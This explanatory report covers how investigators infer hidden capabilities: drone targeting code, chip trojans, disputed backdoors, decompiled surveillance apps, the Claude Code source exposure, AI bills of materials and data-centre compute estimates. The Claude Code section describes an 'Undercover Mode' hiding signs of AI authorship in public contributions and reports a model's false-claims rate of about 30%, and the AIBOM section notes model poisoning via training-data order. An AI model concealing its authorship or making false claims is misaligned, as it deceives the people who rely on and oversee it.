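Investigators had better evidence of autonomy a year later. On 6 July 2026 a Molniya, a cheap mass-produced Russian drone, killed three civilians at a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. The New York Times reported that AI had guided it without a pilot. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), this report was based on accounts from Ukrainian drone experts, military officials and forensic investigators who examined the wreckage. According to Tom's Hardware's summary of the findings, Russian operators launched the drone towards the petrol station and the software chose the final aim point. The drone hit an apartment building on its approach and exploded near people sheltering below.

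The computer modules from this attack and from intact test drones were unencrypted, so investigators could read their contents. They found terrain images for navigation and code listing the kinds of object the drone was to attack. According to Mint's *Is Russia using Nvidia minicomputers to power AI drones?*, the listed targets included petrol stations. The code is evidence that Russia had implemented target selection, which a Jetson alone would not have shown.

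Ukrainian air defence officials also said that none of the roughly six drones in the group had emitted any radio traffic. A pilot can only see and confirm an aim point by radio if the drone transmits, so the lack of traffic supports the claim that the software chose the aim point on its own during that flight. It also helps check the analysis of the module's code, because a mistake in that analysis would not make a radio receiver miss a signal.

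People chose where to send the drone, so the finding of autonomy covers only its choice of aim point. The case for autonomy depends on the drone's code and radio silence, and the public learned of both through Ukrainian officials, who are a party to the war. Reporters saw two damaged guidance systems, and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the recovered modules were Jetson Orins, but this independently confirms only the hardware.

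### Comparing a chip with its design

A chip could also contain a hardware trojan, a secret change to its circuit made, for example, to let an attacker bypass its security. Many companies send their chip designs to an outside factory, where an insider could alter them before production. The marking and data sheet would still describe the original design, so an investigator who relied on them would miss the change.

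In 2023, Endres Puschner and colleagues tested whether a microscope could reveal such changes. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips* describes the experiment. The team had four chips and the design files used to make them. They could not alter finished chips, so one member changed the files, creating 40 small differences between the files and the chips. Without knowing what the changes were or where to look, the others prepared the chips with chemicals and mechanical tools, took thousands of electron microscope images of their lowest layers, and used software to compare the images with the files.

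The team found 37 of the 40 changes, missing none in the 90, 65 and 40 nm chips and three in the 28 nm chip. Chip generations are named after a feature size in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer and denser chips. On the 28 nm chip, a speck of dust can hide a whole row of cells, which are small standard blocks of circuit that each perform one logical operation.

The software also flagged about 500 unaltered cells out of more than 1.5 million, an error rate of about one in 3,000, which the researchers considered very good. But real changes were so rare that only 37 of the 537 flagged cells (about 7%) had been altered. An inspector would have to examine every flag by hand before accusing a factory.

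*Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy et al., 2026) reanalysed the same images with a better detection method, but found that in every generation some cells with different functions look the same. A comparison that finds no differences therefore makes a trojan less likely but does not rule one out. Preparing a chip for this imaging also normally destroys it, so the inspector can examine only a sample and has to assume that the rest of the shipment matches.

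The larger obstacle for outsiders is getting the design file. A company checking its own order has one, but a customer or foreign regulator usually doesn't. Even with the file, comparing it with the chip can only show where the factory departed from the design. The comparison wouldn't flag a function that the designer included deliberately, because it would appear in both. Electrical measurements are another source of evidence. In *Side-Channel Extraction of Dataflow AI Accelerator Hardware Parameters*, Lomet, Salvador and colleagues (2025) recovered settings of a small AI accelerator from its power draw with over 95% accuracy.

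### Two disputed backdoors

A backdoor is a hidden way to get into or control a system without its owner's permission. In March 2025 Tarlogic, a Spanish security company, announced that it had found one in the ESP32, a cheap Wi-Fi and Bluetooth chip that the Chinese company Espressif makes for household devices. Tarlogic had found 29 undocumented commands in the chip's Bluetooth software. A program could use them to read and change the chip's memory, or make the chip appear to be another device.

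Critics replied that only software that already controlled the device could use the commands, so they gave attackers no way to break in. Tarlogic soon began calling them a "hidden feature" instead. Espressif said that they were for internal testing, that nobody could trigger them by radio or over the internet, and that it would release an update to remove access to them. It acknowledged a risk in the less common products where a separate processor controls the ESP32, but an attacker would have to take over that processor first.

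Both companies agreed that the commands existed and worked. Tarlogic had therefore found an undisclosed capability that was useful to an intruder who already had access to the device. But it had not shown that the commands gave an outsider a way in, which they would have to do to count as a backdoor.

There was less evidence for the allegation against Nvidia's H20, an AI accelerator that Nvidia designed for China to comply with US export limits. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the chip. The regulator cited US lawmakers' calls for location tracking in exported chips, and claims by unnamed American experts that Nvidia already had mature technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely. Days later a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster said that a hardware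 backdoor could allow remote shutdown. Neither the regulator nor the account published a test, circuit or code that showed such a function in an H20.

Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors or kill switches. David Reber, its chief security officer, argued in a blog post that adding them would give hackers a weakness to exploit. This is a sensible reason not to add one, but a company that had added one would have the same reason to deny it. The lawmakers' proposals to require tracking are weak evidence for the allegation. If anything, they suggest that their backers did not think existing chips provided it.

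Microscope images probably wouldn't settle the matter. The H20 is several generations denser than the 28 nm chip on which Puschner's team missed three changes. China's complaint was also about the chip's designer, Nvidia, and the images would have to be compared with Nvidia's own design files. A more practical test would be to record everything an H20 server sends and receives, and to examine the software Nvidia supplies with it. If the regulator could shut down an H20 remotely in front of independent witnesses, that would prove the capability exists, but Nvidia has no equally simple way to prove that it doesn't.

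## Reading code, software inventories and official documents

Investigators can often study a system's software without having the hardware, because companies distribute apps and developer tools as packages that anyone can download. Examining a package without running it is called static analysis. The package usually contains compiled code, which people can barely read, so investigators use a decompiler to turn it back into something close to what the programmers wrote. Many developers also replace the names in their code with meaningless letters to deter copying, which is called obfuscation.

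### What the traces in a package show

LeaveHomeSafe, the Hong Kong government's contact-tracing app, let people record visits to restaurants and other venues by scanning QR codes. In 2022 the news agency FactWire decompiled the app and found code for detecting faces, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *Hong Kong govt confirms LeaveHomeSafe app has unused facial recognition feature* (2022). The developer had obfuscated most of this code, but its structure matched a public library (ready-made code) for controlling phone cameras. By comparing the two, FactWire worked out that a file named "a.java" could locate a person's eyes, nose and mouth and estimate whether they were smiling. All seven versions that FactWire examined contained the face module, and neither the app's website nor the app stores mentioned it. Despite the headline, these functions detect faces but do not identify whose they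 are.

The library also reads QR codes, which would be a good innocent reason to include it. The government confirmed that the module existed, but said that it had not known about the module and that the contractor had never activated it. The library's maintainer found that one version of the app passed on a function called "onFaceDetected". This might mean that the app saved something when it detected a face, but he could not tell what. When FactWire ran the app, however, it used only the rear camera, which rarely points at the user. The module was therefore probably not in use.

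Phones make an app ask for permission before it uses the camera, microphone or location. If an app never asks for the microphone, it probably cannot record sound. A granted permission is much less informative, because it covers every use of the sensor. LeaveHomeSafe needed the camera to scan QR codes, and the same permission would have covered face detection.

Packages contain several other useful traces:

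| Trace | What an investigator can learn | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Model file | the model's size, and often its structure and the categories it can recognise | how well it works |
| Text strings, such as labels and error messages | the subjects the software deals with | how they relate to each other |
| Server address | where the software can send data | what the server does with the data |
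| Data fields | what information the software has room for | whether anyone fills the fields in |
| Feature flag, a switch that turns a function on or off | a function the developer has at least started to build | whether the function has been on for anyone |

The size of a model file gives a rough parameter count, about 250 million for a 500 MB file of 16-bit weights. An object detector often comes with a list of the things it can recognise, which is more informative than the file's size.

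### The Xinjiang police app

In May 2019 Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* described an app that police and other officials in Xinjiang, in north-west China, used to communicate with the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP). This surveillance system combines data on the region's residents, many of them Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims, and flags people for officials to investigate. Before the report, Human Rights Watch knew of the system from procurement notices, but did not know in detail what behaviour it treated as suspicious.

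The researchers found the app publicly available online, so they first had to check that it was genuine. Developers sign apps with a digital certificate. Human Rights Watch (2019) explained in an interview that this app's certificate named Hebei Far East Communication System Engineering and matched the certificate of another app the company had released on a Chinese government website. At the time, the company belonged to CETC, a state-owned military contractor, and the procurement notices named a different CETC subsidiary as the IJOP's supplier. A person who knew the app also recognised screenshots of it. The certificate is strong evidence of who made the app, but the claim that officials used it depends on the other evidence.

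An early search for text strings turned up phrases about "religious atmosphere", package delivery and arrest, but the researchers could not tell how these were connected. They then brought in Cure53, a Berlin security company, which spent ten days on the app in late 2018. Cure53's *Analysis-Report Chinese Police App “IJOP”* (2018) describes how its testers had no password, so they used an Android developer command to open individual screens without logging in. Some screens appeared with their menus intact, but others crashed or came up empty because they needed data from the server, so the testers read the code behind those. They never contacted the server, to avoid alerting whoever ran it.

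The code contained a database table with fields for a person's height, blood type, political status, "religious atmosphere", destination abroad and reason for leaving the country. It also listed 36 types of person who deserved special attention and 51 suspicious internet tools, including WhatsApp and many virtual private networks. Some terms made sense only to people who knew the region. For example, one of the 36 types was "followers of Six Lines", and a source in Xinjiang had to explain that the lines referred to religious scholars whom the authorities considered a threat.

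The app also received alerts about people for officials to investigate. An alert about unusual electricity use came with dates and a meter reading, and the official chose a reason from a menu that included renovation, new appliances and tools with no reasonable domestic use. Other alerts concerned people who had stayed abroad too long, phones and identity cards the system had lost track of, and drivers who bought petrol for a car registered to someone else. When the system matched a person at a checkpoint, the code allowed for three instructions: collect information, hold for interrogation or arrest immediately.

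These alerts were also the main evidence about the central system, which Human Rights Watch had not seen. The electricity alert arrived with a reading already filled in, so something outside the app must have supplied it. Human Rights Watch used the same reasoning to conclude that the IJOP drew on records of petrol purchases, package deliveries and people's movements. Inferring a system's parts from what it does is sound, but it cannot identify every source. The researchers could only presume that another system tracked packages and passed the data on.

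They were less sure how the central system chose people. Much of it appeared to follow simple rules, such as investigating anyone who drove a car registered to another person, and Human Rights Watch suggested that it might be cruder than the authorities claimed. The app is weak evidence for this, because an official who receives an alert with a one-line reason would see much the same screen whether a fixed rule or a complex statistical model had produced it. Human Rights Watch called the central system largely a black box and left open how far it used big-data algorithms. It also could not establish how the system detected that someone was using another person's phone, who could share the data, or whether the IJOP exchanged data with systems elsewhere in China. One menu let officials report that a missing person had left Xinjiang, which hints that there was no such exchange.

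The code could not show whether officials acted on the alerts, so Human Rights Watch relied on interviews with former residents. They described officials searching their phones for foreign apps, and checkpoint machines sounding an alarm when residents swiped their identity cards. These accounts closely match what the app does, although residents could not tell which system had set off a checkpoint alarm.

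Cure53 graded each of its 24 findings as proven, evident, assumed or unclear. It wrote that it had proved four human rights violations, but its headings mark three findings as proven, one as evident, 15 as assumed and five as unclear. The scale also combines the technical question of what the app does with the legal question of whether that is a violation. An auditor would do better to grade the two separately.

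Two of the app's apparent functions were leftover code. Human Rights Watch found code for looking up books and suspected that police were scanning books to check for banned titles. Cure53 found that nothing else in the app used this code. It carried the name of a public barcode-reading library and had probably come with that library. Human Rights Watch also wrongly reported at first that the app used technology from Face++, a Chinese face recognition product, to compare people's faces with their identity photos. Megvii, which owns Face++, replied that according to its access logs nobody had actively used the account named in the code. Human Rights Watch then confirmed that the Face++ code was in the log-in function and did not work, and issued a correction. The app did have a function for matching faces to photos, so the error was about who had supplied it.

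### The Claude Code exposure

The IJOP researchers had to reconstruct source code from a compiled app, but in March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the original source code of Claude Code, its programming agent. Anthropic distributes Claude Code in compressed form through npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. DeepLearning.AI's *Inside Claude Code* dates the release of version 2.1.88 to 30 March. That version included a source map, a debugging file that links compressed code to the original text. Chaofan Shou, an intern at the blockchain startup Solayer Labs, found the file and posted a link on 31 March. Anthropic removed the package, but developers had already made more than 40,000 copies.

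The file revealed about 512,000 lines of code, according to VentureBeat's *Claude Code’s source code appears to have leaked* (2026). The code was for the harness, which contributes some of Claude Code's abilities, and did not include the weights of any Claude model. *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code* (Nolan, 2026) adds that an early version of Claude Code had exposed its source in a similar way in February 2025. Anthropic said that the new release contained "some internal source code" because of human error in packaging, and that it exposed no customer data or credentials. This confirmed that the code was genuine, but Anthropic did not mention the unreleased functions that readers were finding in it.

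VentureBeat collected several of these. KAIROS would let Claude Code keep working in the background, and a process called autoDream would tidy the agent's memory while the user was idle. Undercover Mode instructed the model to keep internal information out of its contributions to public software projects. Buddy was a virtual pet in the terminal window.

VentureBeat used the present tense for KAIROS, writing that it "allows Claude Code to operate as an always-on background agent". But it also described KAIROS as a feature flag, which lets a developer write a function and leave it switched off. The name appeared more than 150 times in the source, which suggests that Anthropic had put real work into it but not that any customer had it. *Inside Claude Code* more cautiously called KAIROS and autoDream potential future features.

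A company can change some flags from its own servers at any time, but it fixes others when it builds the program. A blog, Virtual Uncle (2026), counted 44 fixed flags and reported that Anthropic set them to false in the versions it gave to outsiders. No better source confirms the count. If the blog is right, some of the functions may not have been in the program that customers ran, because build tools commonly remove code behind a switch that is fixed at false, though a source map can keep the original text. Anthropic would then have had to ship a new version to turn on such a function, whereas it could have turned on one behind a server-controlled flag without customers installing anything.

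Undercover Mode is harder to assess. VentureBeat concluded from the instructions that Anthropic was already using Claude Code to make unattributed contributions to public projects. This is plausible, since programmers rarely write such specific instructions for a function they do not plan to use. But proof would have to come from the contributions themselves, and the mode is designed to remove the signs that would identify them. Failing to find any in public projects would therefore be only weak evidence that the mode had not been used.

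Readers also misinterpreted names in the code. VentureBeat reported that "Capybara" was the codename for a variant of Claude 4.6, but a draft announcement that Anthropic had exposed days earlier, described by Nolan, used both "Capybara" and "Mythos" for a new and more expensive class of model above Opus, then the company's largest. Readers who took the codename as a sign of a coming release were right. In May 2026, METR added an early Claude Mythos Preview to its chart of the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, and in June Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos 5. This doesn't show that KAIROS or autoDream also reached customers. To find out, an investigator would check Anthropic's release notes, look for the flags in later packages and try to use the functions.

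Developers also recorded test results in comments in the code. One comment gave a false-claims rate of 29–30% for the eighth version of Capybara, up from 16.7% for the fourth. Companies rarely publish such figures, but readers can't compare them with other models' results without knowing what the test counted as a false claim.

### Software and AI bills of materials

Most owners will never leak their source code, but they may supply a software bill of materials (SBOM). An SBOM lists a program's components, usually with their versions, suppliers and dependencies (the other components each one needs). Its main use is in security. When someone discovers a flaw in a version of a library, anyone with an SBOM can check whether their software includes that version.

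An SBOM can also help an auditor decide where to look for an undisclosed capability, if it lists the components inside other components. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (2024) requires an SBOM to cover at least the top-level dependencies, which are the components that a program uses directly. For LeaveHomeSafe, a list of only those would have included the camera library but might have left out the face detector inside it. Auditors who have the package can generate their own SBOM with a scanning tool and compare it with the owner's. A component that appears only in the auditors' SBOM is a good one to ask the owner about first.

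Ordinary software bills of materials (SBOMs) omit much of what determines how an AI system behaves. In early 2024 the US Army asked for advice on an AI bill of materials (AIBOM). According to *Our response to the US Army’s RFI on developing AIBOM tools*, by the security company Trail of Bits, the army proposed three parts: an SBOM for the tools used to build and validate the model; a description of the model, including its architecture, training data and intended use; and a record of where the data came from. Trail of Bits supported the idea but found serious gaps.

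Brown, Travers and Khlaaf, in *Trail of Bits’s Response to PEO IEW&S Automated AIBOM RFI*, recommended adding an inventory of specialised chips, which the proposed AI bill of materials left out. They also pointed out that the proposal did not cover models that a product reaches through another company's API. This gap makes it harder to infer capabilities, because an app that sends its users' questions to a hosted model may list only a small library for making the requests. If the company that runs the model replaces it with a more capable one, the app's bill of materials will stay the same.

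Even a much longer list would leave other gaps. Brown and colleagues note that an attacker who controls part of a running system can load new weights into it, and that a model can be corrupted through the order in which it receives its training data. Neither attack would show up in a list of components. An AIBOM also cannot prove that a particular answer came from the model it describes. Formats for these inventories have improved since 2024, and two common ones, SPDX and CycloneDX, have fields for models and datasets, but the owner still has to fill them in truthfully.

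### What the EU requires developers to document

The EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to choose staff, to document much of the information that outsiders otherwise have to infer. Under Annex IV, the documentation must state the system's intended purpose, the hardware it is meant to run on, the versions of relevant software, and how it interacts with external hardware or software. It must also explain how the software components fit together, what computing resources the developer used to build and test the system, and which models or tools came from other companies. Developers must describe any changes they have planned in advance, which could include enabling a function that is currently disabled by a feature flag.

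Annex XI of the EU AI Act lists what providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, must document. This includes the tasks the model is meant to perform, its architecture and number of parameters, the training data, the training compute and time, and the known or estimated energy use. Several companies that don't publish the size of their models therefore have to keep that figure on file. Free and open-source models are exempt unless the Act classes them as posing systemic risk.

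An auditor can infer more from such a file than the developer states directly. Annex XI does not explicitly ask how many chips the developer used, but an auditor can estimate the number from the training compute and training time. Suppose a file states that training took 6 × 10²³ operations over 30 days, an average of 2.3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. If an H100 achieves 40% of its peak of 10¹⁵ operations a second, the developer needed about 580 of them. If the developer says it has only 100, it has left something out or one of the figures is wrong.

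The Annex XI duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and policing, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside products, such as lifts and medical devices, that have their own safety laws.

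These files go to regulators, not the public. They can also omit capabilities, because Annex IV is organised around the intended purpose and does not require a complete inventory of libraries. A developer could describe a contact-tracing app honestly and in detail without mentioning a face detector it did not know the app contained.

### What procurement notices reveal

Governments that reveal little about their systems still have to buy them, and they often do so in public. A request for proposals describes what an agency wants, and an award notice names the company that won the contract. Human Rights Watch learned from procurement notices that the IJOP took in data from cameras, checkpoints and devices that identify nearby phones and computers, a year before publishing its analysis of the app.

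Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, studied more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) published in 2023 and 2024. They found the requests with keyword searches and a language model, translated them with a language model, and reviewed a large subset by hand, checking the relevant ones against the Chinese text. The PLA asked for tools to make and detect deepfakes, software that recognises people by the way they walk, and a system for controlling more than 80 aircraft at once at distances of over 200 miles. None of the requests was for a major weapons system. Most budgets were small and most deadlines short, often three to six months, which suggests that the PLA wanted experiments and prototypes.

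A request is evidence of what a buyer wants. If anything, it suggests that the office that wrote it did not yet have the function, or did not have enough of it. Award notices are stronger evidence of possession. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, also from CSET at Georgetown University, counted 2,857 AI-related award notices from the same two years. The notices named 1,560 winning organisations, 338 of which had won at least two contracts. Because the notices in one set need not correspond to the requests in the other, dividing 2,857 by 9,000 does not give the share of requests that led to a purchase by the PLA. Even an award does not establish that the supplier delivered a working system or that soldiers use it.

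Both studies cover only what the PLA chose to publish, so its most sensitive projects are probably missing. Probasco and colleagues chose not to count requests by technique or military task, since many were too vague or covered several at once. Their study is therefore good evidence that the PLA has a particular interest, but not of how large that interest is compared with others. Outsiders can't easily check the quotations, because the requests are no longer online and the researchers left out references to individual documents. This matters more when the findings bear on policy. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, by McFaul and Bresnick, two of the three researchers, uses PLA procurement documents as evidence in the debate over export controls.

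### Comparing a stated purpose with a parts list

Investigators who have a system's documented purpose and a list of its parts can compare the two. They should first copy out the purpose in the owner's words, including those in advertisements and sales material, which the AI Act also counts as sources for a system's intended purpose. From this they draw up a requirement tree of what the system needs and check each item against the list. Some needed parts may be missing, and some listed parts may not be needed for the purpose.

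A missing component usually means its work is done elsewhere. The IJOP app, for example, displayed meter readings but had no means of collecting them across a whole region. If an app's owner says it answers questions in plain language but it contains no language model, the investigator should look for a server address. If there isn't one, either the software inventory is incomplete or the app cannot do what its owner claims.

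Surplus parts are more common, and most are harmless. The investigator can ask whether the part came bundled with something the system needs, whether any other code uses it, and whether the developer has built anything specifically for it, such as a screen, a data field or a connection to a server. The book-search code in the IJOP app came with a library, and nothing used it. The app's field for blood type had its own place on a form that officials filled in, so it can't have been an accident. LeaveHomeSafe's face detector falls between these two cases because it came with the camera library, but another function may have used it.

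Chinese authorities justified surveillance in Xinjiang as a way to fight terrorism. Human Rights Watch found the word "terrorism" on what appeared to be only one page of the app, while much of the rest dealt with lawful behaviour such as using WhatsApp or staying abroad. It concluded that fighting genuine terrorism was not a central goal of the system. The rarity of the word is weak evidence for this, because police could search for terrorists without using it. The categories are better evidence, since many of them would flag large numbers of people with no connection to violence. Cure53 suggested an ordinary police use for the electricity data, finding people who grow cannabis or mine cryptocurrency indoors, but this isn't counter-terrorism either.

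The same comparison works for purchases if the investigator reads the itemised list and not just the contract's title. *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026), by the US research group C4ADS, compares the export-restricted, US-designed AI hardware that Chinese universities and research institutions sought between July 2025 and January 2026 with the stated purpose of each purchase. C4ADS found that regional resellers with no established licence to sell Nvidia products often handled the sales of restricted Nvidia chips. It also found that the chips were often buried in large orders covering many products and vendors. An investigator who searched only for contracts to buy AI chips would have missed many of these purchases.

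## Estimating a data centre's computing power from the outside

A data centre's cooling equipment can be used to estimate how many chips it holds, even if the owner never discloses them. Chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, and at a large data centre most of the equipment that removes the heat stands outdoors, where a satellite can photograph it. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the research institute uses such photographs to estimate the number of AI chips at a site. The institute first estimates how much heat the cooling equipment can remove, then how much electricity the computers can use, and finally how many chips that electricity could run. An error at any step carries through to the chip count.

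### Finding and recognising the site

The search usually begins with a news report, company announcement or social media post, which may name only a county. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch AI searched satellite images of the county for freshly cleared land. It then compared the buildings it found there with an Amazon data centre it had already identified in Indiana.

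From above, a data centre looks much like a warehouse or a factory. Three features in combination set it apart:

- cooling units, which are rectangular boxes with fans on top, on the roof or around the building
- backup generators, usually diesel, in a neat row along the side
- a substation, which connects the site to the electricity grid

A large building with only lorries and loading areas around its edges is probably a warehouse, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. No single feature is conclusive. A substation may serve a neighbouring factory, and substations in China or the United Arab Emirates may be hidden inside their own buildings.

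Free ten-metre-per-pixel images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites are detailed enough to show roughly when land was cleared and when a roof was finished. To count cooling fans, an analyst needs commercial images with pixels of about 30 cm or less.

Permit applications contain much of the information that the images lack. Diesel generators pollute the air, so US data centres normally need an air quality permit, and the application gives the number of generators and the capacity of each. Owners often install enough backup to run the whole site, and when they do, the generators' total capacity is a fair guide to the site's peak power. At the largest AI sites, though, backup capacity is increasingly much smaller than peak power. Applications may also contain blueprints, the number of buildings planned and the owner's name. These plans can change. Microsoft, for example, paused work on the second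 phase of its Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin in January 2025.

### From fans to IT power

IT power is the electrical power used by a data centre's computing equipment, without cooling and other overhead. To estimate it, Epoch AI first fitted statistical models to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. Depending on the type of unit, the models predict cooling capacity from the number of fans, their diameter or the floor space the unit takes up. The type matters because an air-cooled chiller, which blows air over coils of refrigerant, removes much less heat per fan than a cooling tower, which evaporates water and has far larger fans. Two formulas then lead from cooling to electricity:

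IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting, which the cooling units also have to remove. Peak power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of all the power a site uses to the power its computers use, measured at full capacity. Without better evidence, Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon, which run very efficient sites, and 1.4 for everyone else. A site whose computers use 100 MW at full capacity would need 120 or 140 MW in total.

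One building at Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 m across. The model gives them a total capacity of 210.5 MW, or about 30 MW a tower. A permit document lets us check this, because it states that the towers can handle 144,480 gallons of water a minute. By the industry's standard conversion, three gallons a minute correspond to one cooling tower ton, and one ton is 4,396 watts:

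144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 W ≈ 211.7 MW

The two figures differ by less than 1%, which is impressive for a measurement from orbit, but this confirms only the cooling capacity. A peak PUE of 1.2 means the cooling overhead is at most 1.2, so 210.5 MW of cooling should correspond to at least 175 MW of IT power. Yet Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* entry, updated in September 2026, lists only 79 MW for each of the three finished buildings, without explaining the difference. Google may have installed far more cooling than its present computers need, as a reserve or to prepare for hotter chips. If so, the fans indicate only an upper limit on a building's computing power, and the true amount may be less than half of that limit.

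### From IT power to chips

If an analyst knows how many chips a site has, the calculation runs from chips to power:

IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × IT overhead

Server power per chip is the power of a whole server divided by the number of AI chips in it. The IT overhead covers computing equipment outside the AI servers, and Epoch AI sets it at 1.14. It trusts this calculation more than the one based on cooling, but owners seldom reveal the number of chips. Usually the analyst has an estimate of the power and wants the chips, so the formula has to be turned round:

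number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

The power per chip comes from the maker's data sheet. The server overhead accounts for the ordinary processors, memory and networking in the same server. Epoch AI calculates this overhead from data sheets for Nvidia chips. For other makes, it uses a single factor of 1.74 for both overheads, taken from the specifications of one Nvidia system, the GB200 NVL72.

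Suppose a site has 100 MW of IT power, and its chips, from a maker other than Nvidia, use 700 W each:

100,000,000 W ÷ (700 W × 1.74) ≈ 82,000 chips

The overhead factor noticeably changes the estimate. Nvidia's H100 also uses 700 W, but Nvidia rates its eight-chip H100 server at up to 10.2 kW, or 1,275 W per chip. With the IT overhead of 1.14, the same 100 MW would run only about 69,000 H100s.

Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert a chip count into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would match the site's total speed. Epoch AI multiplies the number of chips by each chip's peak rate for 8-bit numbers, then divides by the H100's rate of 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. That is twice the H100's rate for 16-bit numbers, which were long standard in training. If each of the 82,000 chips could do 1.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, the site would have about 62,000 H100-equivalents.

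### Guessing the type of chip

The estimate depends on which chip the site uses, which satellite images cannot show. Epoch AI infers the chip type from who owns the site and when it began operating. It estimates which companies bought which chips in each quarter, and assumes that a chip goes into service about one quarter after its sale. For a Microsoft data centre running by the second quarter of 2025, it would assume Nvidia B200s. For a Google site opened in early 2026, it would assume a mix of two generations of Google's own chip, the TPU.

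The Omaha figures show how much this assumption affects the result. The entry lists the same IT power for every building, but the computing each one adds to the site rises tenfold.

| Building | Start of operation | IT power | Computing added, in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 79 MW | 40,000 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 79 MW | 48,000 |
| 3 | June 2026 (estimate) | 79 MW | 111,000 |
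| 4 | January 2028 (projection) | 79 MW | 304,000 |
| 5 | July 2028 (projection) | 79 MW | 401,000 |

Newer chips do more work per watt, so the trend is reasonable. But an investigator who misdated the chips by a year or two could easily get the computing power wrong by a factor of two or more, even if they knew exactly how much electricity the data centre used.

A mistake about the owner could distort the estimate just as much. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* entry describes a Chinese campus with chips "possibly owned and used by ByteDance", the company behind TikTok, and estimates that they are Huawei's Ascend 910C. On that basis, the site's 221 MW gives 123,000 H100-equivalents. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis showing that the newest Nvidia chips do about 2.5 times as much computing per watt. If the campus somehow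 had those instead, the photographs would look the same and the estimate would be far too low.

Estimating the chips at a site from ownership data can also be circular, because some of Epoch AI's ownership data comes from its own studies of data centres, including Amazon's and xAI's. Epoch AI says it makes these estimates using only ownership data that is independent of those studies.

### How accurate the estimates are

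According to Epoch AI, an estimate of IT power has an 80% chance of being within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For the hypothetical 100 MW site, the range is about 71 to 140 MW, or 59,000 to 115,000 chips. This range doesn't account for uncertainty about the type of chip.

There is little evidence behind the figure. Epoch AI knew the true cooling capacity in only two cases, and its estimates were nearly perfect in both. Where it had another reference value, such as an estimate based on the number of chips, the model's result was between 77% and 118% of it. But the largest error was initially higher, and Epoch AI then adjusted the model using the same reference values. A model will fit the cases used to adjust it, so its accuracy is better judged on new sites. The error could in principle be larger, since product specifications suggest that a unit's true capacity can be anywhere from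 half to twice the prediction, depending on how the owner runs it.

Combining several kinds of evidence about a site improves the estimate. For each building at OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six figures for total facility power, ranging from 139 to 190 MW. Some were direct reports of the power capacity, and others came from the cooling and chip models. Epoch AI chose 147 MW as the most trustworthy. The campus has eight such buildings, for a total of about 1,180 MW, or 840 MW of IT power at a peak PUE of 1.4. Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus to rival US Stargate*, an article on research by SemiAnalysis, puts the campus at about 820 MW. The close agreement is encouraging, although both figures may come from the same company statements.

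The worst published error came from misidentifying the equipment. Epoch AI applied its cooling tower model to Microsoft's Fairwater site and got 1.5 GW, but the units were air-cooled condensers. The researchers noticed the mistake because 1.5 GW was unrealistic for a building of that size. A similar mistake that made a 100 MW building look like 150 MW would have been much harder to catch. Counting the fans more carefully would not have helped, because the error would have affected every unit on the roof equally.

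The method does not work for some designs. Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious fans outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. At Galaxy, a Chinese campus described by Tom's Hardware, liquid-cooled and air-cooled servers share one water loop, so the site does not need a conventional central chiller plant. An analyst who expected to find chillers there could badly underestimate its computing power. Epoch AI expects designs like Amazon's to become less practical as chips run hotter, which is plausible, but an owner who wanted to hide a site would have a reason to accept the extra cost.

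### Huawei's campus at Horinger

In November 2026 Epoch AI applied the method to one of China's largest AI data centres, a campus Huawei has built at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) describes three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. Two zones have dense rows of cooling towers and chillers on the roofs. In the North zone, one building had three towers and a few small chillers, and another had no visible cooling.

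Cottier and Bye concluded that the North zone was unlikely to contain powerful AI chips. The absence of cooling is better evidence here than it would be at an Amazon site, because Huawei put plenty of visible cooling on the same type of building nearby. Huawei could still be planning to install more, since it added several towers to one South zone building after the structure was otherwise complete. But the equipment that Cottier and Bye examined in the North and South zones had not changed for at least six months.

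For the four buildings with dense cooling, the model gave 286 MW of IT power. Xataka reports that the full study checked this against the substation, which implied 304 MW, and the backup generators, which implied 230 MW. The three figures are within a factor of 1.4 of each other, but they all measure how much power the equipment could support, not how much the computers were using.

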